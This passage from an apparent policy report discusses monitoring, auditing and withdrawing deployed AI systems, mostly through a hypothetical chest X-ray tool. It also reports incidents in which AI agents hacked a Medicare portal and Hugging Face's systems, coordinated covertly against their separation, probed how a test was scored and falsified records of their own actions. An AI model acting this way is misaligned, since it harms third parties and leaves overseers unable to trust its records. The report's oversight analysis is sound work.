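None of these methods is good enough alone, but a certifier can combine them and decide doubtful cases by how much harm a mistake could do. If an update to the refund chatbot turns out badly, the shop loses some money and can restore the old version the same day. The certifier could reasonably let the shop release the update with the certificate marked as under review, provided the shop keeps the last certified version ready. A patient whose collapsed lung goes unnoticed may suffer permanent harm, so a doubtful update to LungFlag should wait until the review is over.

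## Monitoring a deployed system as data, users and settings change

LungFlag can start to miss more collapsed lungs even if its developer never updates it. The hospital may buy a new scanner, admit older patients or hire radiologists who trust the program too much. Change control doesn't cover these changes, so someone has to monitor the program in use. González and colleagues complain that no rule defined who should notice that a medical AI model had become unreliable, or when its developer should retrain it.

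### What a hospital can watch

| Evidence | Example for LungFlag | When the hospital has it | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Patients' ages, scanner models, image brightness | The same day | Many changes do no harm |
| Outputs | Share of images flagged | The same day | Right and wrong flags look alike |
| User behaviour | How often radiologists overrule the program | The same day | Agreement can mean trust or inattention |
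| Confirmed outcomes | CT scans, later diagnoses | After hours, months or never | Nobody discovers some of the misses |

The hospital's computers record LungFlag's inputs and outputs and how people use it, but these records don't show whether its answers were right. Suppose 100 out of every 10,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung. If LungFlag finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 8% of the other images, it flags 882 in total. If it gets worse and finds only 85, it flags 877, and that drop is too small to notice from the number of flags alone.

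User behaviour is just as hard to interpret. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports a talk by Marcus Schabacker, who runs ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit. He warned that a hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray and still not know how often the clinician catches serious errors. Airports test whether screeners notice weapons by occasionally adding a picture of a fake one to the scan of a real bag and recording whether the screener spots it. A hospital could do the same with old X-rays of known collapsed lungs, though it would have to make sure that nobody mistakes a test X-ray for a current patient's and acts on it.

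Confirmed outcomes are the only direct evidence of whether a medical system's predictions are still accurate, but they arrive late, and some are never recorded because the patient goes to another hospital. A correct warning can also prevent the outcome that would have confirmed it. If a sepsis alert leads doctors to treat a patient early and the patient never gets worse, the record looks much like that of a false alarm.

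Missing outcomes can make a program look better as it gets worse. Suppose LungFlag misses ten of every 100 collapsed lungs, and the hospital later discovers five of the ten. The hospital then knows of 95 cases and calculates a miss rate of 5.3%. Later, LungFlag misses 15 of every 100. Radiologists are now checking unflagged images less carefully, so the hospital discovers only three of the 15. It knows of 88 cases and calculates a miss rate of 3.4%.

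To address this, the hospital can have a radiologist reread a random sample of the unflagged images. In the example with 10,000 X-rays, about one unflagged image in 900 contains a missed case, so finding 25 of them would take roughly 23,000 readings. The hospital can save work by sampling more heavily from images that LungFlag almost flagged, then weighting the results as in the gift-card example.

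Better records would help too. González and colleagues want radiologists to fill in a fixed template instead of writing free text, mainly so that developers can retrain their models on new cases. A template would also let a computer compare LungFlag's output with the radiologist's finding for every patient. This is still a weaker check than comparing the output with a CT scan, because the radiologist may have made the same mistake.

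AI systems that write text are harder to score, since two different reports on the same X-ray can both be acceptable. Pennic (2026), in *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*, describes a contract to develop a "jury" of language models that would evaluate AI-written radiology reports across a million exams. A jury could evaluate far more reports than doctors have time to read. But the models may make some of the same mistakes as the system they grade, so doctors would still have to check a sample of their verdicts.

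### A drift test on inputs

A drift test compares recent inputs with earlier ones. One of the simplest is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which works on any measurement that a computer can put in order, such as age. A hospital could use it on LungFlag's patients as follows:

1. When it installs the program, the hospital saves the ages of 1,000 patients as a reference.
2. A year later, it collects the ages of 1,000 recent patients.
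3. For each age, it calculates what share of each group is that age or younger, and finds the age at which the two shares differ most.
4. It compares this largest gap with a threshold. For groups of n and m patients, a threshold of about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(n × m)) gives a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 1,000 patients in each group, that is 6.1 percentage points.

If 40% of the earlier patients were under 60 but only 30% of the recent ones are, the gap is at least ten points and the test raises an alarm.

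The alarm shows that the patients are older, but LungFlag may still be working well. For example, it might detect 94% of collapsed lungs in patients under 60 and 90% in those 60 and over. If the patients with collapsed lungs have aged in the same way as the rest, its overall detection rate would fall only from 91.6% to 91.2%, so a clear change in the inputs would lead to just four more misses per 1,000 patients with collapsed lungs.

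With more data, the test raises alarms over even smaller changes. If each group contained 100,000 patients, a gap of 0.6 points would trigger one. Testing many measures at once adds false alarms, as it did with the chatbot's 40. The hospital should therefore decide beforehand how large a gap would matter to patients, and investigate only gaps above that size.

The test can also miss a fall in accuracy. The bank's fraudsters change which transfers are fraudulent without changing their size or timing. An X-ray scanner with a new setting might blur fine detail while leaving the average brightness the same. Training several models on the same task and recording how much their answers differ, a method González and colleagues recommend for estimating uncertainty, can help detect unfamiliar images. Frequent disagreement suggests that the images differ from the training data, although the models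 could also agree on a wrong answer.

### A sequential test on errors

To learn whether LungFlag is missing more collapsed lungs, the hospital has to count errors among confirmed cases. It will want to check the count often, but more checks mean a higher chance of a false alarm. If it runs a separate test each month, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in two years is 71%.

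Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known one, the sequential probability ratio test, during the Second World War. Here it compares two possibilities, that LungFlag misses 10% of cases and that it misses 15%:

1. The hospital starts with a score of zero.
2. Each time it confirms a collapsed lung that LungFlag missed, it adds ln(0.15/0.10), or 0.405. Each time it confirms one that LungFlag found, it adds ln(0.85/0.90), which lowers the score by 0.057.
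3. If the score reaches ln(0.80/0.05), or 2.77, the hospital concludes that the miss rate has risen. If the score falls to ln(0.20/0.95), or −1.56, it concludes that the rate has not risen. Between those limits, it waits for the next case.

Seven misses in a row would trigger the alarm. The limits give roughly a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a true rise to 15%. By Wald's approximation, the test needs an average of about 125 cases if the miss rate is still 10% and about 155 if it is 15%, though some runs take far longer.

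This version ends with a verdict, but LungFlag might get worse the next day. For permanent monitoring, the hospital can use a variant called a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. It resets the score to zero whenever the score would become negative, so a long good period doesn't hide a later decline. A CUSUM never ends with a passing verdict, and it eventually raises a false alarm. The hospital has to choose a limit that makes false alarms rare enough for staff to keep taking alarms seriously.

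### How long a hospital has to wait

A test that looks only once, at the end, makes the waiting time easiest to calculate. To detect a rise in the miss rate from p₀ to p₁, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of success, the hospital needs about this many confirmed cases:

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 15% takes about 250 confirmed collapsed lungs. The hospital would expect 25 misses among them if the rate had not changed, and would raise the alarm at about 34. A small hospital that confirms ten collapsed lungs a month would need about two years to reach 250. Twenty such hospitals that pooled their data would need less than six weeks.

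If LungFlag got worse at all 20 hospitals and each checked it using only its own data, the program would miss about 250 extra collapsed lungs before the checks finished, compared with about 13 if the hospitals pooled their data.

The calculation assumes that every hospital changes alike. When only some of them change, the others dilute the signal:

| What happens to the miss rate | Average across the 20 hospitals | Cases needed | Time with pooled data |
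|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 10% to 15% at all 20 | 15% | 250 | under six weeks |
| Rises from 10% to 13% at all 20 | 13% | 670 | three to four months |
| Rises from 10% to 15% at ten | 12.5% | 950 | five months |
| Rises from 10% to 15% at one | 10.25% | 90,000 | 37 years |

In the last case, the affected hospital would find the problem sooner from two years of its own data. Pooling therefore works best for a faulty update that reaches every customer at once, and works badly for a new scanner or an inattentive department at one hospital. Analysts can group the cases by scanner model or program version, but this leaves fewer cases in each group. The hospitals also have to confirm cases in the same way, because one that orders more CT scans will find more misses.

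The second row of the table shows the decline from 90% to 87% that incident reports would hardly ever reveal. A single small hospital would need more than five years to detect it, and LungFlag's certificate lasts only three.

### Losses so far, and what monitoring lacks

Few studies follow one AI system's accuracy through years of real use, and the best-known cases come from the pandemic. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis model because it was raising false alerts after COVID-19 changed the mix of patients. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues described the episode in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

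A change in patients doesn't always make a model less accurate. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examined chest X-rays from before and after COVID-19 appeared. It found that a model's accuracy was a poor indicator of whether its inputs had drifted, and that detecting drift depended heavily on the number of images. A hospital may therefore raise an alarm over a program that still works if it monitors only inputs, or get no early warning if it monitors only accuracy.

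Another reason for the lack of evidence, González and colleagues suggest, is that many medical AI products had been on the market for only a few years and had yet to show a critical decline. The size and speed of any decline will vary by product, so one hospital's experience is a poor basis for setting everyone's inspection dates.

Hospitals often can't tell whether their AI is making mistakes. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, and many of their jobs involve finding such mistakes. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey didn't count correct outputs, so these figures aren't error rates, and many of the tools were note-taking programs or chatbots rather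 than diagnostic devices.

The most thorough list of what is missing is in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It draws on three workshops with more than 200 participants and a review of 87 papers. Participants wanted trusted standards for monitoring methods, agreed baselines, and thresholds at which a deviation should trigger a review. They reported trouble detecting drift and finding reliable correct answers to compare outputs with. Logs are often scattered across several systems. Participants also disagreed about, or had no answer to, basic questions such as who should do the monitoring and who should act on the results.

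This is a collection of expert complaints, so it can't show how common each problem is. It does suggest where research lags behind practice. Problems with the way people use AI made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, where security was more prominent. Some participants also warned of the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. For LungFlag, that would mean monitoring image brightness because the computer already records it, while nobody rereads the unflagged images.

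A certifier can confirm that a shop records how many customers its chatbot annoys, but without an agreed baseline, the certifier can't judge whether 4% is too many.

The US government is paying for research on some of these gaps. The FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes work on detecting changes in inputs, monitoring outputs and finding out why performance changes. Healthcare IT News' *HHS to fund AI-enabled medical device maintenance tools* describes PRECISE-AI, a separate federal programme whose sponsors are concerned that hospitals can't automatically monitor and maintain the AI they use.

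### Whether safety is a property of a model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety depends on where and how people use a model, so it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without naming a setting. They therefore question whether anyone could certify a model as safe, even with perfect monitoring.

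Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks someone into opening a dangerous link or attachment. The text of a phishing email may be identical to that of an honest one. A model asked to write a polite email about an attached invoice has no information about what the sender will attach. If it refused to write any such email, it would be useless to honest businesses. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in email filters. They still see a role for testing models, as an early warning of what attackers may soon be able to do.

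The argument is strong against a general certificate of safety for a language model, but tests of the model are still relevant. A model that can't plan a complicated cyberattack can't do so in any setting, so testing its abilities can establish an upper limit on some harms. New tools may raise that limit, which is another reason to record the model's tools in the certificate.

A certifier can test the whole application where people use it. Singapore tried this in 2025 with its Global AI Assurance Pilot. The AI Verify Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms tested the organisations' applications rather than the underlying general-purpose models.

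The pilot's report, published in May 2025, had practical lessons for certifiers. Testers and deployers first had to work out together which failures mattered in the deployer's setting. Suitable test data rarely existed, so they often had to create some. Checking the steps inside an application, such as which document it had retrieved, also helped, because the final answer alone might not be enough to locate where an error began. The organisers recommended care and human checks when using language models to grade answers.

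The pilot shows that outsiders can test an application in its setting, but it is much weaker evidence that such tests prevent harm. The participants were volunteers, and a test lasting a few months can't show whether an application keeps working after its users or data change. Testing in place also requires the deployer to give the tester access. A criminal running a downloaded model on a private computer won't do that, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies to deliberate misuse.

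### Certifying the place of use

If harm depends on the setting, a certifier can examine the hospital as well as the AI system. On 1 December 2026 the American College of Radiology (ACR), the professional body of American radiologists, announced what it calls the world's first accreditation for radiology facilities that use AI. According to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026), the accreditation program will start with ten pilot sites in early 2027.

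The ACR will assess how a facility chooses, installs, governs and continuously monitors its AI, along with its security and staff training. It will also look at local acceptance tests, in which a hospital tries an AI system on its own patients before relying on it. Facilities will have to keep an inventory of the AI they use. If the inventory includes version numbers, it would be similar to an airline's record of which computer each aircraft carries. The programme also covers some AI that the FDA doesn't regulate as a medical device. For that AI, a hospital may have no regulator's findings to start from.

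An acceptance test at one hospital has limited statistical power. If the hospital tries LungFlag on 200 known collapsed lungs and the program finds 184, the detection rate is 92%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 95%, so the hospital could not be sure that LungFlag meets the certified 90%. At ten cases a month, the test would also require 20 months of old images.

A visiting assessor can check that the hospital ran the test, trained its staff and kept its inventory. The assessor would learn more by asking how large a decline the hospital's monitoring could detect, and how soon. A small hospital might follow every procedure and still need two years to notice that LungFlag's misses had risen by half. An accreditor could require a hospital with too few cases of its own to join a data-sharing group.

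The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, has worked on a broader approach with the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies. In September 2025 they published guidance with seven elements, including governance, staff training, ongoing quality monitoring, and confidential reporting of AI safety problems. They planned to follow it with detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification.

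The Joint Commission's AI monitoring could eventually reach far more hospitals than the ACR's ten pilot sites. Hospitals can use the commission's ordinary accreditation to qualify for payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. Few hospitals could ignore AI monitoring if the commission moved it from its voluntary certification into that accreditation.

Such a requirement would be hardest on small hospitals, which have the fewest cases to learn from and the fewest data specialists. In a December 2025 letter, the American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health organisations, asked the FDA to focus oversight after deployment on higher-risk devices, according to 24x7's *AHA urges FDA to adopt risk-based oversight*. It also asked the agency to address hospitals' lack of infrastructure and resources. That problem is real,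 although the association also has a financial interest in the matter because its members would bear much of the cost of monitoring.

### Tracking devices across hospitals

On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI-enabled medical devices perform in real use. Two weeks earlier, Schabacker had said the work would help develop a way to evaluate such devices over time. He was looking for hospitals to take part but gave no timetable or contract value, according to Health Data Management.

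Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that ECRI will form an advisory group of hospitals, recruiting until March 2027, and analyse about 12 months of data. It will then publish interactive dashboards and independent evaluation reports. Yesil describes this as building infrastructure rather than enforcing rules, so a poor result would not by itself take a device off the market.

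The project could provide the pooled data that a single hospital lacks, but only if enough hospitals use the same device. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, so twenty hospitals with 15 devices each might have few in common, and they might run different versions of those they share. ECRI could get clearer results by first choosing a few widely used devices and then recruiting hospitals that have them.

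Coleman and Pencina (2025) proposed a similar network a year earlier in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, written for the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank. They point out that the FDA can order a manufacturer to study a device after sale, but considers this power limited and lacks the staff to use it much more widely. They want hospitals, manufacturers and electronic health record suppliers to run a shared registry, with the FDA setting high-level goals.

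The plan has two kinds of check. For devices that adapt to new data, the manufacturer's original test would be repeated at intervals that grow longer if the device proves stable. Reusing the old test keeps costs low because experts have already labelled the correct answers. For devices whose outputs vary because of how they are programmed, the registry would collect errors and safety events from actual use. The registry would store both kinds of result as totals, so that analysts could compare hospitals.

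Repeating the original test would not reveal a change in the patients. Coleman and Pencina also limit the extra checks to devices that may give different answers to identical inputs and could do significant harm. LungFlag always gives the same answer to the same image, so it might not receive either check, even if a new scanner made it less accurate.

Participation would be voluntary. Coleman and Pencina expect manufacturers to join because early warnings could spare them lawsuits and damage to their reputation. But manufacturers might also worry that a registry would create evidence for lawsuits. The hospitals most willing to join are probably those that already monitor their AI well, so the registry's results could be better than the national average.

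### Who holds the data

An auditor checking LungFlag's miss rate would have to collect information from the developer and often from more than one hospital. With the refund chatbot, the shop knows which refunds it should have paid, and the company that supplies the model may keep its own logs. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that developers of general-purpose models don't know how people use them unless a deployer collects and shares that information.

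Privacy law limits what these organisations can hand over. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. Removing names isn't always enough, because the time and details of a conversation can identify the person who had it. González and colleagues add that data protection rules may prevent developers from keeping all the patient data they once used. A developer that has deleted its old images can't rerun its system on them for a later audit.

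Sharing only totals avoids much of this problem. In Coleman and Pencina's registry, software inside each hospital would read the individual records and send out anonymous summaries, without giving the manufacturer access to patients' files or the hospital access to the manufacturer's code.

An auditor can't check a total without seeing some of the records behind it. If a hospital reports 25 misses among 250 cases, it may have overlooked others, and the total doesn't show whether most of the 25 patients were women. The auditor could work inside the hospital, recheck a random sample of records and take away only the result. If 60 rechecked records contain no mistakes, the 3/n rule puts the share of misclassified records at no more than about 5%. To find misses that the hospital never recorded, the sample would also have to include unflagged images.

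Contracts can block access even where the law allows it. AI suppliers often promise business customers confidentiality, and Rao and colleagues cite such promises as a reason companies can't share information from monitoring. Some participants in NIST's workshops also said that companies have little incentive to reveal facts that would help society but embarrass the company. A hospital has the most bargaining power before it buys, so that is when it should insist on the right to give a certifier its error counts, the program's version history and access to a sample of records.

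## Incident reports, investigations and withdrawal

Suppose a hospital does get access to LungFlag's data and discovers that the program has started to miss more collapsed lungs. The developer can correct the program, an authority can warn other hospitals, and the certifier can suspend the certificate, but only if someone tells them.

### Who must report, and how soon

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
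|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A high-risk system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | A national authority |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving one of the most advanced models | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
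| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Incidents defined along similar lines | 72 hours | State officials |

The EU limits closely resemble those for medical devices. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that the Commission wants to avoid double reporting, so where a sector already has equivalent rules, only breaches of fundamental rights would need a report under the AI Act. LungFlag's developer would report a missed diagnosis under device law, while the developer of a hiring program would report unlawful discrimination under the AI Act. According to another law firm, Freshfields, a deployer that can't reach the developer within 24 hours must report the incident itself. The authority then has seven days to act. The duty applies only to high-risk systems, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the rules for these systems start in December 2027 at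 the earliest.

California's list is much shorter, with four kinds of incident. Theft or alteration of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control over a model count only if someone dies or is injured. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

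Many failures would not qualify. The Decoder reports that in May 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR documented 44 incidents at four large AI companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. If nobody is hurt and the damage is modest, such an incident counts in California only if it is of the fourth kind. Ziosi describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later policy and urges the state to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, but a list this narrow makes that harder.

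None of the three laws requires anyone to send incident reports to a certifier. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73* obliges the developer to cooperate with the notified body during an investigation, but only "where relevant". European device law gives notified bodies access, through an EU database, to incident reports about the devices they certified. An AI certifier that wants the same access has to put it in its contract. The simplest clause would require the developer to send the certifier a copy of every report on the day an authority gets one.

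### The Medicare breach

A reporting deadline starts only when somebody knows about the failure. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

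OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). He also complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell Australia (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

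The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took 54 days to find and document the breach and another 29 to send an email, and the Australian government took the last nine. A 15-day reporting deadline starting on 12 August would have brought the email forward by two weeks, and a 72-hour deadline by almost four weeks. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, which depended on how well OpenAI monitored its own agents.

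California's law probably didn't require a report, because the breach injured nobody. Even if the law had required one, it would have gone to California officials rather than to the government whose portal the agent had entered.

### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face reported cutting off their access on 13 July. Sixteen days later OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August.

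Three investigators, one of them from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted the limits of this selection, OpenAI ran a broader search and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. In total, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

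METR also checked whether the records were complete. It drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this it estimated that it had records of a little over 90% of the relevant activity. An auditor of the refund chatbot could similarly sample refunds from the shop's bank records and look for the conversations that led to them.

The transcripts were too long for people to read in full. METR says most were very long, often many millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Even at a million tokens each, the whole set would hold about a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 years to read full-time. METR therefore gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. The model made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some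 time, it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and METR could not rule out that it had lied.

The analysis used about $400,000 of model time, which OpenAI provided as free credits. METR took no other payment. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that OpenAI supplied the means for an inquiry into its own agents. METR also needed OpenAI to raise its usage limits and switch off safety filters that interfered with the analysis. The $400,000 is a small sum for OpenAI, but few certifiers could spend that much on reading the evidence from one incident.

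METR concluded that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their actions seemed aimed more at learning how the test was scored than at stealing its answers. Some also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small-scale falsifications. The NTSB doesn't have this problem, because an aircraft can't edit its flight recorder, but investigators of AI agents need records that the agents can't access.

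The inquiry left out most of what a certifier would want to know before restoring a certificate. OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the period under review. That period ended on 13 July, although agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that date. METR did not examine how well the safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate.

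OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR states that, apart from cases it marks in the text, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits that the risk of a harsh report discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its findings. METR had no legal right of access, so the concern was reasonable.

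### Waymo's audits and the school buses

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, invited auditors in without waiting for an incident. In 2024 TÜV SÜD, a German testing company separate from TÜV Rheinland, reviewed Waymo's programme for working with emergency services (Waymo, 2024). In 2025 Waymo announced two more TÜV SÜD audits (Waymo, 2025; CleanTechnica, 2025). One covered its process for writing and managing its safety case, the documented argument that its cars are safe enough to drive without a human. The other covered remote assistance, in which a car sends a question about a confusing scene to a person elsewhere.

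Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses for weeks. The fault appeared with a software release on 20 August 2025, according to the company's filing with NHTSA, the federal regulator for car safety (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that change, the feature sometimes treated a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way and moved it on.

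The first known case was on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it very likely that there had been other cases. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It reported no collisions.

Waymo published the audit results after the failure, about four weeks into a federal investigation and while it was still installing the fix. TÜV SÜD's findings may still have been correct. It read policies, interviewed staff and compared both programmes with industry guidance, but neither audit tested how the cars drove. Waymo's announcement encouraged a broader reading of the results by saying that the remote assistance audit "verifies over a decade of engineering rigor and operational excellence".

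That audit was more relevant to a later failure. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the worker answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers did no better. One wrong answer doesn't contradict the audit's finding that training and procedures were in line with industry practice, but the audit announcement gave no rate of wrong answers. TÜV SÜD could have estimated that rate by testing workers on recorded scenes with known answers.

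Austin's school district had its own evidence from bus cameras that film vehicles passing illegally. It documented 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars and asked the company to stop driving at the times when children travel to and from school. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of the passes came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo had reassured the district about its software updates, though some of those cars may not have had the fix yet. The district could only ask, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined to suspend service.

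In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the known violations happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replies that it has received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). The January case suggests how violations can continue even when a fix works as designed. Waymo had corrected the software problem that made cars move off, but this car moved off because a person gave it the wrong answer.

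### Ways to withdraw an AI system

Few developers have as much control over their deployed systems as Waymo. It owns all the cars that run its software, so it can update them without anyone's permission, and it can withdraw the system from some conditions while keeping it running in others. When it found a fault that could take cars into closed construction zones at speed, it restricted freeway driving until it had a remedy, according to a recall letter from NHTSA. It tightened its weather limits in response to a fault that could take cars into standing water, according to another NHTSA letter.

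| Means | Who controls it | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring an earlier version on the developer's servers | Developer | The faulty version, for every customer | Faults that the earlier version shares |
| Updating customers' machines | Developer and customer | The faulty version where the update arrives | Machines that are offline or whose owners refuse |
| Limiting where or how people use it | Operator | The riskiest uses | The fault itself |
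| Deleting published weights | Developer or hosting site | New downloads from that site | Every existing copy |
| Suspending a certificate | Certifier | The right to claim certification | The system |
| A legal order | Public authority | Use by anyone who obeys or can be forced to | Use abroad or in secret |

OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o for everyone. It could not have done this with a model whose weights it had published, because anyone who had downloaded them could keep running the faulty version. The developer can only publish a corrected version and ask people to switch. A certifier should therefore assume that no one can withdraw a published model, and ask for stronger evidence before release than it would for the same model on the developer's own servers.

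A suspended certificate stops a system only if a law, a contract or an insurer requires a valid one. Suspending a government permit for driverless cars stops them directly. In October 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise had to take its driverless cars off the state's roads at once. By contrast, if TÜV SÜD had withdrawn its findings about Waymo, Waymo's taxis could have kept running.

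Quick withdrawal can also destroy evidence. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, a sensible precaution that prevented METR from questioning the model. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Keeping a sealed copy of the withdrawn version, with its settings and logs, would let the developer act immediately and still allow investigators to test the system.

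### Permits that a computer can revoke

*AI Deployment Authorisation* would make revocation take effect automatically. Each use of a high-risk system in each country would need a digital permit. An assessor would score the system from 0 to 100 on each of five criteria: risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, human control and the quality of its records. The system would normally have to reach a threshold on all five, so that high accuracy could not make up for a missing off switch. Where lives are at stake, the lower end of each score's confidence interval would also have to reach it.

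The permit would carry an expiry date, a digital signature and a fingerprint of the evidence behind it. Grounds for revoking it would include a serious incident, inaccurate evidence, a change beyond the approved scope or a stricter threshold. A hospital's computer could look up LungFlag's status every morning. Today, the hospital might not hear for months that a certifier had suspended a certificate. This is the most useful part of the proposal, and certifiers could adopt it without the scores.

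The scoring rule is wrong as written. The paper defines risk as the expected probability and severity of harm but approves systems whose scores are high enough, so a more dangerous system would pass more easily. The scale is presumably meant to run the other way. Even with that corrected, someone would have to decide what 70 out of 100 for "alignment" means, and the paper reports no trial in which assessors tried to do so.

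It also relies too heavily on cryptography. A cryptographic fingerprint shows that nobody has altered a document since the assessor filed it, but not that the document was true. PIP could have fingerprinted its false paperwork about Nusil gel, and every later check would have matched.

A registry also cannot revoke a permit until someone detects the problem, which in LungFlag's case could take a small hospital two years. Faster triggers would cause more mistakes. If 5,000 systems had permits and each wrongly lost its permit once in ten years, wrongful revocations would average more than one a day. Since the proposal lets insurers, regulators and infrastructure operators each end an authorisation, it would need a very quick appeals process.

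The paper borrows much of its design from website security certificates, which have had mixed results. Browsers that could not check whether a certificate had been revoked have often let people continue to the site. Partly for this reason, the industry is cutting the maximum life of website certificates in stages, to 47 days by 2029. AI permits could also be short-lived, so that a certifier could withdraw one by declining to renew it. Each operator would still need a rule for what to do when the registry is unreachable. A hospital could reasonably keep using LungFlag, because a radiologist reads every image anyway, while a driverless taxi should finish its trip and park.

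The paper proposes that insurers first enforce the permits by refusing to cover systems without one, and predicts that laws will follow from 2027. This could work for hospitals and ports that can't operate without insurance, but it would do less to restrain a company rich enough to cover its own losses. It also wouldn't have applied to either of OpenAI's two incidents in 2026, because those agents were running inside the company, where no customer or insurer could have asked for a permit.

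## Auditors' access, independence and competence

Outsiders see only what OpenAI agrees to show them about the agents it runs internally. To judge an audit of such a company, a reader needs to know how much the auditor saw and who paid for the audit.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that auditors can state how much confidence an audit supports. At each higher level, auditors have more access and rely less on trust.

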